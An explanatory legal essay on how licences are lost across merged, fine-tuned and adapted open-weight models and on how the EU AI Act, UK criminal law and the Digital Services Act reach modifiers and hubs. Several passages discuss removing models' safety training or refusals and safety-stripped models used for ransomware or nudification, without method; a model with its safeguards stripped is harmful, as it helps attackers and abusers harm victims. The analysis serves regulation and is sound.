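Models in the same family can have different licences. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), an interpretability study, lists three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 under Apache 2.0 and the 3-billion-parameter version as non-commercial only. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but Chae and colleagues found that neither the licences nor the model cards refer to it. It is hard to see how that policy binds someone who downloads a Qwen model under Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights without limiting use.

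### A merge with three licences

Suppose that someone merges three models with the same architecture.

- Parent P is under Apache 2.0.
- Parent L is a fine-tune of Llama 3.2, to which Meta applies the same naming and notice rules as to Llama 4. Its maker followed them.
- Parent N is under CC BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that requires credit and forbids commercial use.

The person who made the merge uploads it free of charge as "Night Owl", with no licence or notices. A redistributor converts it to run on home computers and labels the converted version Apache 2.0. A company trusts the label and runs that version in a paid service.

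| Who | Terms broken | Who could sue |
|---|---|---|
| Merger | P: no licence text or notices. L: wrong name, no "Notice" file, no copy of Meta's licence. N: no credit | P's developer, Meta, N's maker |
| Redistributor | The same terms again. The label also offers commercial use, which N's maker never allowed, and omits Meta's use limits | P's developer, Meta, N's maker |
| Company | N: commercial use. L: no "Built with Llama" or copy of the licence | N's maker, Meta |

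The person who merged the models did not break the non-commercial condition, because the upload was free. The company did not break Apache 2.0, because running a model on its own servers does not distribute it. The maker of parent L might also have a claim, because Meta's licence lets people who modify its model own their changes, but only if copyright covers those changes.

N's maker has the strongest grievance, because the company is earning money from work they reserved for non-commercial use. Their case depends on copyright, since the company has no agreement with them. If copyright covers the weights, the company's honest reliance on the label is not a defence to infringement in the United States, though it may reduce the damages. If copyright does not cover the weights, N's maker probably has no case. Meta is in a slightly better position against the person who merged the models, because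 that person may have accepted its terms when downloading parent L. The company would struggle to recover its losses from the redistributor, because Apache 2.0 disclaims any warranty that the file is free of other people's rights.

The person who merged the models could have avoided these problems in a few minutes by starting the new model's name with "Llama", attaching the three licences with their notices and credits, and marking the model as non-commercial. The redistributor would then only have had to copy the page.

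Some merges inherit licences that cannot be satisfied together. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Supply Chain Galaxy*, traced a real merge, NeuralLLaMa-3-8b-DT-v0.1, whose page names three parents, and found 19 ancestors. One was Meta's Llama 3, another was under CC BY-NC, and a third was under CC BY-NC-SA, which requires derivatives to keep the same licence and forbids extra restrictions. Meta's licence imposes such restrictions, so nobody can satisfy both, and on a strict reading the merge should not be public.

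### How often terms get lost

Han and colleagues also ran automated licence checks on 908,449 Hugging Face models with a declared parent or offspring. They flagged 55.46%, mostly because the licence was missing, unknown or at odds with the model's name. The licences of 13.2% of the models omitted restrictive terms from further up the lineage, for example because someone had relabelled a Llama 3 model as Apache 2.0. The pattern varied with the kind of derivative.

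| How people made the derivative | Parents without a licence | Derivatives without a licence | Restrictive licence replaced by a permissive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 4.49% | 56.67% | 1.59% |
| Fine-tuning | 10.22% | 25.92% | 8.05% |
| Merging | 35.86% | 62.50% | 3.03% |
| Quantization | 21.96% | 29.73% | 4.06% |

People who make adapters mostly omit the licence, while those who fine-tune whole models are more likely to replace it. Han and colleagues suspect that people who have spent money and used private data on fine-tuning come to regard the result as entirely their own. Many of the missing licences may be due to automatically generated model cards. Laufer and colleagues found that about 30% of derivatives have a model card containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", and that only fine-tunes and adapters have such cards.

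A blank field is less harmful than a false label because it gives the user no assurances. The 55.46% therefore measures poor records more than broken licences. It also leaves out anyone who hid a model's parents, since the checks relied on declared links.

When licences change, they tend to become looser. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative models and found that the licences differed in 14.98% of them. Google's Gemma terms most often changed to Apache 2.0 or MIT, although the Gemma terms require anyone who modifies a model to pass them on. Laufer and colleagues infer that the pull towards openness is stronger than the fear of enforcement.

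Other studies follow licences into finished software. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from a data set through a model to an application on GitHub. Where every link had a known licence, permissive terms survived the whole chain in 95.1% of cases, while each kind of restrictive terms survived in fewer than 7%. Of 321 licensed applications that use StarCoder, a code-writing model with a responsible-AI licence, 314 showed no sign of that licence. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 35.5% of steps from a model to an application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones.

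These figures probably overstate the number of breaches. An application's code can be under an MIT licence while the model it downloads remains under different terms. The developer breaches those terms by copying the weights without their licence or using them in a forbidden way, and comparing licence labels cannot detect either. The studies are better evidence that users don't find out about the restrictions. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) found a conflict of some kind in 52% of the software supply chains it examined. Conflicts between models and their bases arose mainly where developers combined permissive licences with AI-specific ones.

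In a study of uncensored web applications, Lin and colleagues found that operators violated the licences of at least 25.5% of the open models behind those applications.

A hub could prevent much of this loss with small changes to its upload form. When an uploader names a parent, the form could fill in the parent's licence and notices and ask for a reason if the uploader changes them. It could also warn someone who is about to put "Apache 2.0" on a model with a Llama parent. Han and colleagues have shown that software can make such licence comparisons for hundreds of thousands of models.

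### Why developers rarely enforce their terms

The best-known enforcement attempt concerned copies rather than derivatives. In March 2023, Meta sent takedown notices over unofficial repositories that hosted its first Llama model. It relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that protects a site from liability if it removes material after a copyright owner complains. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta gave up as copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices. Under the DMCA, a site may restore contested material unless the complainant sues, so Meta would have had to go to court and argue that it owned a copyright in the weights. At the end of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce limits on how people use a model, even where the misuse was plain.

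A model developer has good reasons not to sue. If it sued and lost, the judgment could confirm that copyright does not cover weights, which would weaken every licence it had issued. The defendant might be an anonymous hobbyist with no money. The model developer also has to discover the breach, and Chae and colleagues note that it has no practical way to monitor models running on other people's machines. OpenAI, by contrast, could close the account of a developer who had used its model to imitate a US presidential candidate.

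Derivatives are also good publicity for the original model. When Google announced Gemma 4, it highlighted more than 100,000 variants of its models, and it has little to gain from suing the people who made them.

Copyright owners whose works went into training data have more reason to act. Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, circulated under an MIT licence label until a Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a related dispute over pirated books, and a court approved the settlement in July 2026. Jewitt and colleagues stress in their study of mislabelled licences that a model's licence cannot grant rights its developer never had. A deployer with a perfect record of licences for every parent model may still face a claim from someone whose book was in the training data.

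### Should licences restrict use?

The best argument for use restrictions is that many people obey them voluntarily. Klyman, in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, points out that most companies and individuals are not bad actors and may follow a clear policy even if nobody enforces it. A company's lawyers will usually refuse a model whose terms forbid the planned use. In a survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 48.8% of developers who publish models and 34.7% of those who use them called the licence critical to their choice. A ban on removing safeguards also gives the base developer a clear reason to ask a hub to take down a model that violates it, even if the developer never sues.

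The restrictions do little to stop the people licensors worry about most. A licence will not deter someone who plans to make malware, and a user further down the lineage may never see it. The restrictions also burden honest researchers. Klyman cites a finding that none of seven major developers with such policies fully exempted research. An outside team that removes a Llama 4 model's safeguards to test how easily they come off would break Meta's rules, unless Meta made an exception.

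Use restrictions also let private companies decide what other people may do with a model. The older Gemma terms forbid sexually explicit chatbots, which are lawful for adults in many countries. Klyman found that the policies of two Chinese developers, Baidu and DeepSeek, prohibited content "undermining the state's religious policy". A merged model can inherit several sets of restrictions written in different countries, and no authority exists to reconcile them.

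Supporters of open source object on principle to licences that restrict use. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, does not accept licences that discriminate between fields of use. A developer that adds restrictions may also lose the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models. Google said its move to Apache 2.0 would spare developers from having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service".

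Chae and colleagues want licences written for open-weight models, with a standard use policy in the binding text. This would solve the conflict between a permissive licence and a separate list of prohibitions, and one common list would make merges much easier to license. The list should be short and limited to grave harms, because each extra restriction gives ordinary users another reason to ignore the whole licence. It should also exempt safety research. Even a well-written standard would leave the copyright question open. A legislature or court would have to answer that question before a developer could rely on the licence against someone who never agreed to it.

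## Whether the EU AI Act applies to those who modify a model

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has public enforcers, whereas a developer who wants to enforce a licence must go to court at its own expense. The Act also applies whether or not anyone owns the weights. Its rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on August 2, 2025. Almost nobody who publishes an adapter or a merge has duties under those rules, because the European Commission links the duties to the amount of training, and most modifications need very little. The Act's separate rules for finished AI systems apply to some people the model rules don't cover, and since December 2, 2026 they have included a ban on "nudification" systems.

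### Is it a general-purpose model, and is it on the EU market?

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Some models qualify without meeting these criteria, and others meet them but don't qualify. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech doesn't qualify, however much training it had.

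Small models can fall on either side of the 10²³ FLOP threshold. In the Commission's worked examples, a language model with 3.8 billion weights took 7.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, which is below the threshold. Another with only 600 million weights took 1.3 × 10²³, which is above it, because its developer used about eleven times as much text. An image generator with a billion weights took almost exactly 10²³. Many hobbyists make adapters for image generators of about that size, and it is uncertain whether those generators count as general-purpose models.

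An adapter cannot generate anything by itself, so it makes sense to assess the base model with the adapter loaded. The Commission treats fine-tuning as one way to modify a general-purpose model.

A developer who uploads a model to a public hub places it on the EU market if Europeans can download it, even for free. The developer, rather than the company that runs the hub, then counts as the model's "provider" and has the provider's duties under the Act. Hubs have other duties under platform law. It makes no difference where the provider lives, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

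The Act could therefore apply in principle to a hobbyist in Canada, but they would probably have a good defence. It covers only models that people supply "in the course of a commercial activity", paid or unpaid. The Commission refers to its Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, for the meaning of such terms. Under the guide, occasional supplies by hobbyists normally don't count as commercial, and it also matters how regularly someone supplies products and why. Someone who posts one adapter for fun is probably outside the Act, but a redistributor with thousands of uploads or a creator who sells early access would find it harder to argue that they are.

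A developer can also keep a model off the EU market by clearly excluding its distribution and use there, including its use inside other people's products. Whoever then builds the model into a product for the EU becomes the model's provider. Meta's licence for the multimodal Llama 4 models probably doesn't meet this condition, because it still lets Europeans use finished products that contain the model.

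### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act recognises that fine-tuning a model can produce a new one, but it doesn't specify when the modifier becomes the new model's provider. The Commission considers the modifier a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means large-scale risk from the most advanced models, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

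The Commission treats a modification as an indication of significant change if it used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it does not.

For most language models, the Commission accepts the usual rule of thumb:

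training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

A model might have 8 billion weights and be trained on 15 trillion tokens, while an adapter for it might be trained on 50 million tokens, roughly 500 novels' worth of text.

| | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Training the original model | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Threshold for a modifier | One third of that | 2.4 × 10²³ |
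| Fallback, if the modifier can't estimate the original figure | One third of 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| Training the adapter | 6 × 8 billion × 50 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ at most |
| Merging two fine-tunes | 6 × 8 billion | 4.8 × 10¹⁰, none of it training |

The adapter's estimated training compute is one hundred-thousandth of the threshold. The actual amount is lower still, because the factor of 6 includes calculating an update for every weight, and a LoRA leaves most weights frozen. On one Nvidia H100 processor, at the speed and utilisation the Commission assumes in its own examples, training the adapter would take about 80 minutes. Reaching the threshold would require further training on 5 trillion tokens, which would take the same processor about 15 years.

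For this model, the fallback is about a seventh of the ordinary threshold, so, oddly, a modifier who knows less about the original model faces a stricter limit. This rarely matters for adapters, because their training compute is also far below the fallback.

### Why the Commission set the bar so high

The Commission's April 2025 draft set the threshold at about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for every model, according to *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, a summary by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The final threshold for the 8-billion-weight model is 80 times higher. But even the draft would not have covered ordinary adapters, since the example adapter uses less than a thousandth of the draft figure.

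EU product law treats a product as new only after important changes, and the Commission wanted the same approach for models. It expects modifications above the threshold to change a model enough to need new documentation and to use enough data to raise new copyright questions. It also made the threshold relative so that people who modify small models wouldn't be at a disadvantage. Few modifications reach the threshold today, and the Commission describes it as mainly a rule for the future, when people may use more computation to modify models.

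The European Commission adds a practical reason on a question-and-answer page: most developers should be able to build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden. That argument is strong when applied to the duties in question, which are mostly paperwork. Requiring a compliance file for each of the thousands of derivatives uploaded to Hugging Face every day would make little sense.

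### Duties of a modifier who crosses the threshold

A provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. A modifier's documentation, copyright policy and summary need to cover only the modification and the data used for it. The original developer keeps its own duties, so both it and the modifier may have to comply, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* points out.

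When someone modifies a systemic-risk model enough to cross the threshold, the Commission presumes that the modified model has systemic risk too. The modifier must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

The open-source exemption frees providers from the documentation duties and from having to appoint a representative, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. It never applies to models with systemic risk. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use, and the licence must let anyone use, change and share the model.

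- A ban on commercial use loses the exemption, so a merge with a CC BY-NC parent would not qualify.
- A rule that large companies need a separate licence also loses it.
- Requirements to give credit or to keep the same licence are acceptable. So are proportionate safety restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk.
- The provider may not charge for the model. Collecting users' personal data counts as a charge unless the provider does so strictly for security.
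- Gating is compatible with the exemption if the checks are reasonable and don't unfairly exclude people, for example by country.

Most people who publish on hubs are not providers, so they will not need the exemption. It matters more to developers of base models and to companies that continue training these models on trillions of tokens.

### What a measure of computation misses

Someone can remove a model's safeguards by editing its weights, with little or no training, and stay far below the threshold. A company that trained the 8-billion-weight model on 6 trillion tokens of legal and medical text would become a provider even if it left the safeguards intact.

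The Commission acknowledges that training compute is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and it promises to judge each case on its facts. An official could therefore try to apply the underlying test directly and argue that removing the safeguards was a significant change. This would be difficult for a small model. Removing them adds no knowledge or skill, so it is hard to call it a change in capabilities. It also does not change the systemic risk, because the Act reserves that term for the most advanced models.

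The argument is stronger for a model above 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's foreseeable effects on public safety, which may well be worse once the model refuses nothing. But the Commission doesn't let developers avoid the systemic-risk class by pointing to their safeguards. This suggests that it assesses the risk as if the safeguards weren't there, in which case removing them wouldn't change the assessment. The question-and-answer page is also less favorable to the argument than the guidelines are, because it presents the one-third figure as *the* circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

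Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a hybrid test that keeps a compute threshold but adds "consequence scanning", a structured assessment of whether the modification introduces a risk or worsens an existing one. They also want a database of general-purpose models and their modifications, and joint testing of the base and modified versions. Their test would cover a model whose safeguards have been removed, but it would be harder to apply, because a volunteer can estimate compute more easily than predict how other people will use a modified model.

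Even a better test would trigger the wrong duties. If the person who stripped the refusals from the 8-billion-weight model became its provider and released it under an open-source licence, they would have to adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data, though someone who edited the weights directly may have none. Neither duty would require them to restore the refusals or warn anyone. A lower threshold would help only if lawmakers attached a more useful duty to it, such as declaring that the safeguards have been removed.

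### Chains of modifications and merges

Suppose ten people modify the 8-billion-weight model in turn, each training it on another 600 billion tokens. Each uses 2.9 × 10²² FLOP, which is below both the threshold and the fallback, but together they use 2.9 × 10²³, which is above the threshold. The guidelines don't specify whether the "original model" for the tenth person is the first developer's model or the ninth person's version.

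It is unclear whether successive changes count together toward the threshold, even when a single modifier makes them all. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) identifies this gap in the guidelines and notes the Act's emphasis on responsibility over a model's whole life cycle, which could support counting them together. The question makes almost no practical difference for adapters shared on hubs, because it would take 100,000 adapters like the one in the example to reach the threshold.

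To decide whether a model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commission counts the computation that went into any weights merged into it, but the guidelines don't spell out whether a base model shared by several parents counts once or once per parent. Suppose a hobbyist merges 14 fine-tunes of the 8-billion-weight model. Counting the base for every parent gives 14 × 7.2 × 10²³, or just over 10²⁵ FLOP, which would put the merge in the same category as the world's most advanced models. Counting it once gives about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP and is plainly the better reading, because the developer trained the base only once.

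The European Commission's guidelines also don't specify whether a parent model's training counts towards the one-third threshold for a merged model. If one parent had 6 trillion tokens of extra training, whoever trained it crossed the threshold. Someone who later merged it with another model in ten minutes did no training, so treating them as a provider would be harsh. Still, they may have published a model that differs greatly from the original.

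### What the base developer must do about modification

The Act's model rules do not require the developer of the 8-billion-weight model to find out how easily others can remove the model's safeguards. If the developer releases the model under an open-source licence, the rules require only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life, even if they release the weights openly. The Commission holds those who heavily modify a model responsible partly because the original developer "cannot reasonably foresee" how such large changes will affect systemic risk. This implies that developers can be expected to foresee smaller, more common changes, and removing refusals is among the most predictable of these.

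The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply, is more specific. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to use safeguards that can withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and to take into account how they release the model. This standard is demanding for open weights because public tools can strip even strong safety training, as Orr found. A developer who tests honestly may conclude that refusal training is not enough. It could then filter dangerous material out of the training data, release the model in stages, or keep the weights private.

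The Commission considers later changes part of the same model only when the developer, or someone acting on its behalf, makes them. If an unrelated third party removes the safeguards from a copy, that copy is therefore not clearly the developer's model, and the third party is not its provider. The developer has to plan for such copies before release and respond to incidents, but nobody has a continuing duty to look after the copy itself.

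### A company that uses a stranger's adapter

The Act distinguishes models from AI systems. According to the European Commission's help desk for the Act, a model becomes a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A company that combines a base model with a stranger's adapter and sells the result as a chatbot under its own name is the provider of that system. The company must design the chatbot so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

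Much heavier duties apply if the system is high-risk, for example because it ranks job applicants. The provider then needs a risk management system, records of what the system does, human oversight and training data that meets quality standards. The data standards are a serious obstacle, since the provider rarely knows what data a stranger used to train an adapter.

Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) summarises draft guidance from May 2026 under which a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses. A company with a general chatbot therefore has reason to state clearly which uses it rules out. A customer who then turns the chatbot into a recruitment tool can become the provider of the resulting high-risk system.

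Another rule is hard to follow when the uploader is anonymous. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of any model or component inside it must sign a written agreement covering the information, technical access and help that the provider needs. People who publish components under an open-source licence are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models. A standalone adapter is probably a component. A complete merge may well be a general-purpose model, and the provider would then need a contract with an anonymous uploader. The amendments also introduced fines for breaking this rule.

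The same amendments postponed the high-risk rules, which will apply from December 2, 2027, to uses such as recruitment, education and law enforcement, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Companies can use the extra time to replace merged models made by strangers with models whose history they know.

### The ban on nudification systems

Since December 2, 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that make child sexual abuse material. Both prohibitions apply regardless of the amount of training involved, and even if the system is released under an open-source licence.

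A provider breaks the ban if the system is meant to produce such material. It also breaks the ban if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that users can get without "significant technical modification", and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it and to correct misuse. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make such material.

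Several of the Hugging Face Spaces that AI Forensics examined in June appear to fit the second description, because their models undressed people on request and their code didn't check what users asked for. Spaces are systems, since each has an interface. Developers who still offer these Spaces in the EU and have not added safeguards are probably breaking the law.

The law is less clear about someone who shares only an adapter. An adapter that puts an actress's face into a pornographic image generator is a component, not a system, however obvious its purpose. Someone who packages it with the generator and an interface clearly provides a system, but someone who uploads only the file may not. An authority could still argue that the file and a free program together amount to a system. The preamble to the amendments mentions open-source releases, so lawmakers expected the ban to cover some downloadable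 software, but it would have been better to name adapters.

The phrase "significant technical modification" will also cause disputes, because the amendments don't define it. For example, it is unclear whether loading an adapter into an image program, which takes a few clicks, counts as significant. If it does, the program's provider is responsible only for what the program does without adapters. Otherwise, the provider has to guard against adapters that make the program produce fake nudes.

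AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), written before lawmakers agreed the text, warned that the ban could overreach against open-source developers. It argued that those who take reasonable precautions should not be liable when others misuse their systems or get round the safeguards. The final text largely follows this view. It requires only reasonable measures, and the preamble adds that corrections should take into account how the provider released the system. This is fair, because a developer cannot update a copy on someone else's computer, but it also means that old, unprotected versions will stay in use.

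People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers under the Act, so it does not apply to a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home, and criminal law has to deal with such cases.

### Who can enforce these rules

The Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching their duties. It can also demand information, test models and order providers to withdraw them from the market. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, expects these to intensify, and will use its formal powers when discussions fail.

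The 2026 amendments did not change the rules on modifiers. Their only direct change to the providers' chapter concerns how the Commission assesses codes of practice. The amendments gave the AI Office sole authority over most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and over AI built into the largest online platforms. National authorities supervise most other systems, including a chatbot that a company builds from someone else's base model and a stranger's adapter.

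A company that builds on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office if the model's provider neglects its duties. If the problem is in a third party's adapter or merge, the complaint will usually fail, because the third party is not a provider and so does not have those duties.

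## Whether other laws reach the uploader or the hub

Few people who publish adapters or merges have duties under the AI Act's model rules, but other laws may apply to them or to the hub. A law can cover the file, the act of publishing it, the service that hosts it, or what people make with it. In July 2025, Transformer reported that neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had explicitly banned distributing tools for making nonconsensual sexual images. The UK has since passed such bans, and Texas has a narrower one. None of these bans makes it illegal to publish a language model merely because someone has removed its safety training.

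### Possessing the file

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for use in creating images of child sexual abuse, or in facilitating their creation. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

The definition of "thing" includes "a program, information in electronic form and a service", so the offence covers a file of weights of any size. An adapter made for this purpose facilitates the creation of abuse images once someone loads it with a base model, which it needs to generate anything. The offence also covers a merge of such an adapter with a general image generator, if someone merged them for that use. It probably covers a repack too, because possession and supply depend on what the thing was made for, and converting the file to a smaller format doesn't change that.

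Because the offence depends on purpose, it reaches files that compute thresholds miss. Training an adapter on 20 pictures of a child for 15 minutes takes less than a ten-thousandth of the computation in the AI Act's lowest threshold for modifiers. A court applying the UK offence needs evidence of what the maker wanted, such as the training pictures, the file name or messages to buyers. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes offenders who train models on abuse imagery or on one child's likeness and sell them to others. It also reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, discovered a web page with links to models of 128 named victims.

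Because the offence depends on purpose, it does not cover general image generators that can produce abuse images but were not made to. According to the factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", but this is the government's aim, not an exemption in the Act. Developers must rely instead on the requirement that prosecutors show what the model was made or adapted for. An offender may try to use the same protection by describing an adapter of a child's face as a fashion tool.

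Someone accused of possessing or supplying the file has a defence if they can prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. Redistributors who convert thousands of models automatically may need this defence. The defence would be weak if the file's name or model card revealed its purpose, even if the redistributor never read them.

A hub doesn't commit the offence by storing a user's file if it did not know what the file was when it was uploaded and promptly disables access once it finds out. It therefore has no duty to search, but after a clear report it can no longer claim that it didn't know. Managers who knowingly allow their company to commit the offence are personally liable. Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*, a law firm's summary, adds that the Act makes companies criminally liable for any offence that a senior manager commits within the scope of their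 authority. This rule previously covered only certain economic crimes.

Moderators and researchers can also commit a crime merely by keeping such a file. The Act protects people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and ministers will be able to authorise organisations to hold these models for testing. Moderators should judge a suspected file by its page, settings and lineage, and leave testing its output to an authorised body.

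The offence may not be in force yet. The Act became law on April 29, 2026, but most of it takes effect only on dates ministers choose. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that only certain provisions took effect on June 29. In late August, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked the offence as "prospective" throughout the UK, with no start date. Until the offence takes effect, these models remain legal to own in the UK, although the images they produce are not.

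Under that text, the offence differs slightly within the UK. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland it covers models for making drawings and cartoons of child abuse as well as realistic pictures, while in Scotland it covers only models for making photographs and images that look like photographs.

The United States has no close federal equivalent. Its law on child abuse images covers stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image", and a prosecutor could argue that this includes an adapter, but the argument seems weak. The phrase fits an encoded picture much better than weights that contain no particular picture, and the British government considered the models legal even though British law has long had similar wording.

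In the EU, the AI Act now bans systems that make child abuse material, but it is uncertain whether this covers an adapter. In its 2025 position on a new directive, the European Parliament backed a criminal offence for AI systems "designed or adapted primarily" for child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation was still urging the EU to act in 2026, after finding more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025.

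### Publishing the file

Some laws punish people for making or supplying a tool without making it a crime to own one. According to Wiggin, the UK Act bans making or supplying "purported intimate image generators", better known as nudification tools. The Home Office published guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on October 15. The guidance indicates that the government is preparing forces to use the new offences, but it is unclear when the offences take effect.

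An app that undresses people in photographs is plainly a generator. An adapter that adds an actress's face to a pornographic model is a harder case, as it is under the AI Act's ban, because courts may treat the adapter as only part of a generator. A merge of the adapter and the pornographic model is a complete generator, so the merge and any repack of it are easier to bring within the ban.

The Act also makes it an offence to create, supply or make available an AI chatbot that produces certain proscribed content. This offence is more relevant to a company that runs a model with its safeguards removed than to the person who uploaded the weights, because weights become a chatbot only when someone adds software for chatting with the model.

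For a model advertised as a ransomware tool, older laws on computer crime may work better than any law on AI. Section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply an "article" intending it to be used for hacking, or to supply one believing that such use is likely. An article includes any program or data in electronic form, so weights qualify. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish people who intentionally distribute programs "designed or adapted primarily" for attacks on computer systems. Before applying those rules to a model, a court would have to decide whether weights are a program.

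These laws depend on the uploader's state of mind, and a model's page is often the best evidence of it. A prosecutor could use the page Stokel-Walker found, where the makers claimed to have tested their model on working ransomware, but would get no such help from a page offering the same weights for authorised testing. Most safety-stripped models aren't advertised for any particular crime. A prosecutor could still argue that someone who publishes a model with strong hacking skills and no refusals must expect criminals to use it, but would have to prove what the uploader actually believed.

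The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in effect since January 1, 2026, forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing child abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. The state's attorney general enforces it through civil penalties. Uploaders can easily deny sole intent, because an adapter that generates nude images of an actress can also generate clothed ones. It is also unclear whether a standalone adapter counts as an AI system. A complete merge or repack avoids that question, but the state would still have to prove sole intent.

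### Hosting in the European Union

The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out what a host must do about content that other EU laws or national laws already forbid. Its definition of illegal content covers any information that breaks the law "in itself or in relation to an activity", which is broad enough to include an adapter, a merge or a repack. The host's duties depend on its size.

| Kind of service | Main duties |
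|---|---|
| Any host, however small | Accept and act on notices of illegal content; give uploaders reasons for restrictions; report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety |
| A platform with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in both turnover and assets | The same, plus a complaints system, access to out-of-court settlement, suspension of people who often post plainly illegal content, and a public record of its reasons |
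| A platform or search engine designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | The same where relevant, plus yearly risk assessments, measures to reduce those risks, and independent audits |

Hugging Face is too large for the small-company exemption. The European Commission decides which services are very large and must meet stricter duties. *L'Europe classe ChatGPT parmi ses services les plus surveillés* (Lellouche, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT as a search engine and Reddit and Roblox as platforms. Hugging Face was not among them. A hub designated as very large would also have to meet the stricter duties, with which OpenAI got four months to comply.

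Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), anyone can send a host a notice, which should give the exact address of the upload and explain why the upload is illegal. If a careful host could tell from the notice, without a detailed legal examination, that the upload is illegal, the host risks liability unless it acts quickly. The DSA does not let governments impose a general duty to monitor everything users upload.

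A notice obliges the hub to remove an upload only if some other law makes the upload illegal. A language model stripped of its safeguards is usually legal in itself, so a notice about one creates no such duty. But the AI Act's ban on systems that undress people on request took effect on December 2, and it covers Spaces that do this. In July, AI Forensics argued that the ban would be misdirected because the tools are hosted on Hugging Face and need not be apps, as Stan reported. That objection is strong for downloadable adapters, but a notice can now identify a Space that undresses people as an illegal service.

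The duty to give reasons for restricting an upload could do more for openness than the duty to remove uploads. When Hugging Face disabled a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for offensive cyber work, it gave Stokel-Walker no explanation. Under the DSA, a hub must tell an affected uploader in the EU which law or rule the upload broke and how to contest the decision. This duty also applies to milder measures, such as making an upload harder to find. A platform of Hugging Face's size must send these explanations, without personal data, to a public database run by the Commission. The database comes close to a public log of removals, though the explanations need not include file hashes.

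Hugging Face's public reporting system also looks inadequate under the DSA. A host may tell an uploader who reported their content only where this is strictly necessary, but a report on Hugging Face opens a discussion that everyone can read.

### The French referral of July 2026

Loupia reported that France's high commissioner for children referred Hugging Face to the Commission, Arcom and Pharos, which have different powers. Under the DSA, the Commission directly supervises only very large services, so it has little authority under that law over Hugging Face unless it first designates the company as one. It could pass the case on or use the information in its work on the AI Act.

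Arcom, the media regulator, also coordinates enforcement of the DSA in France. If Hugging Face's main EU establishment is its Paris office, Arcom could itself examine how the company handles notices, explains its moderation decisions and deals with repeat offenders, and it could seek a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

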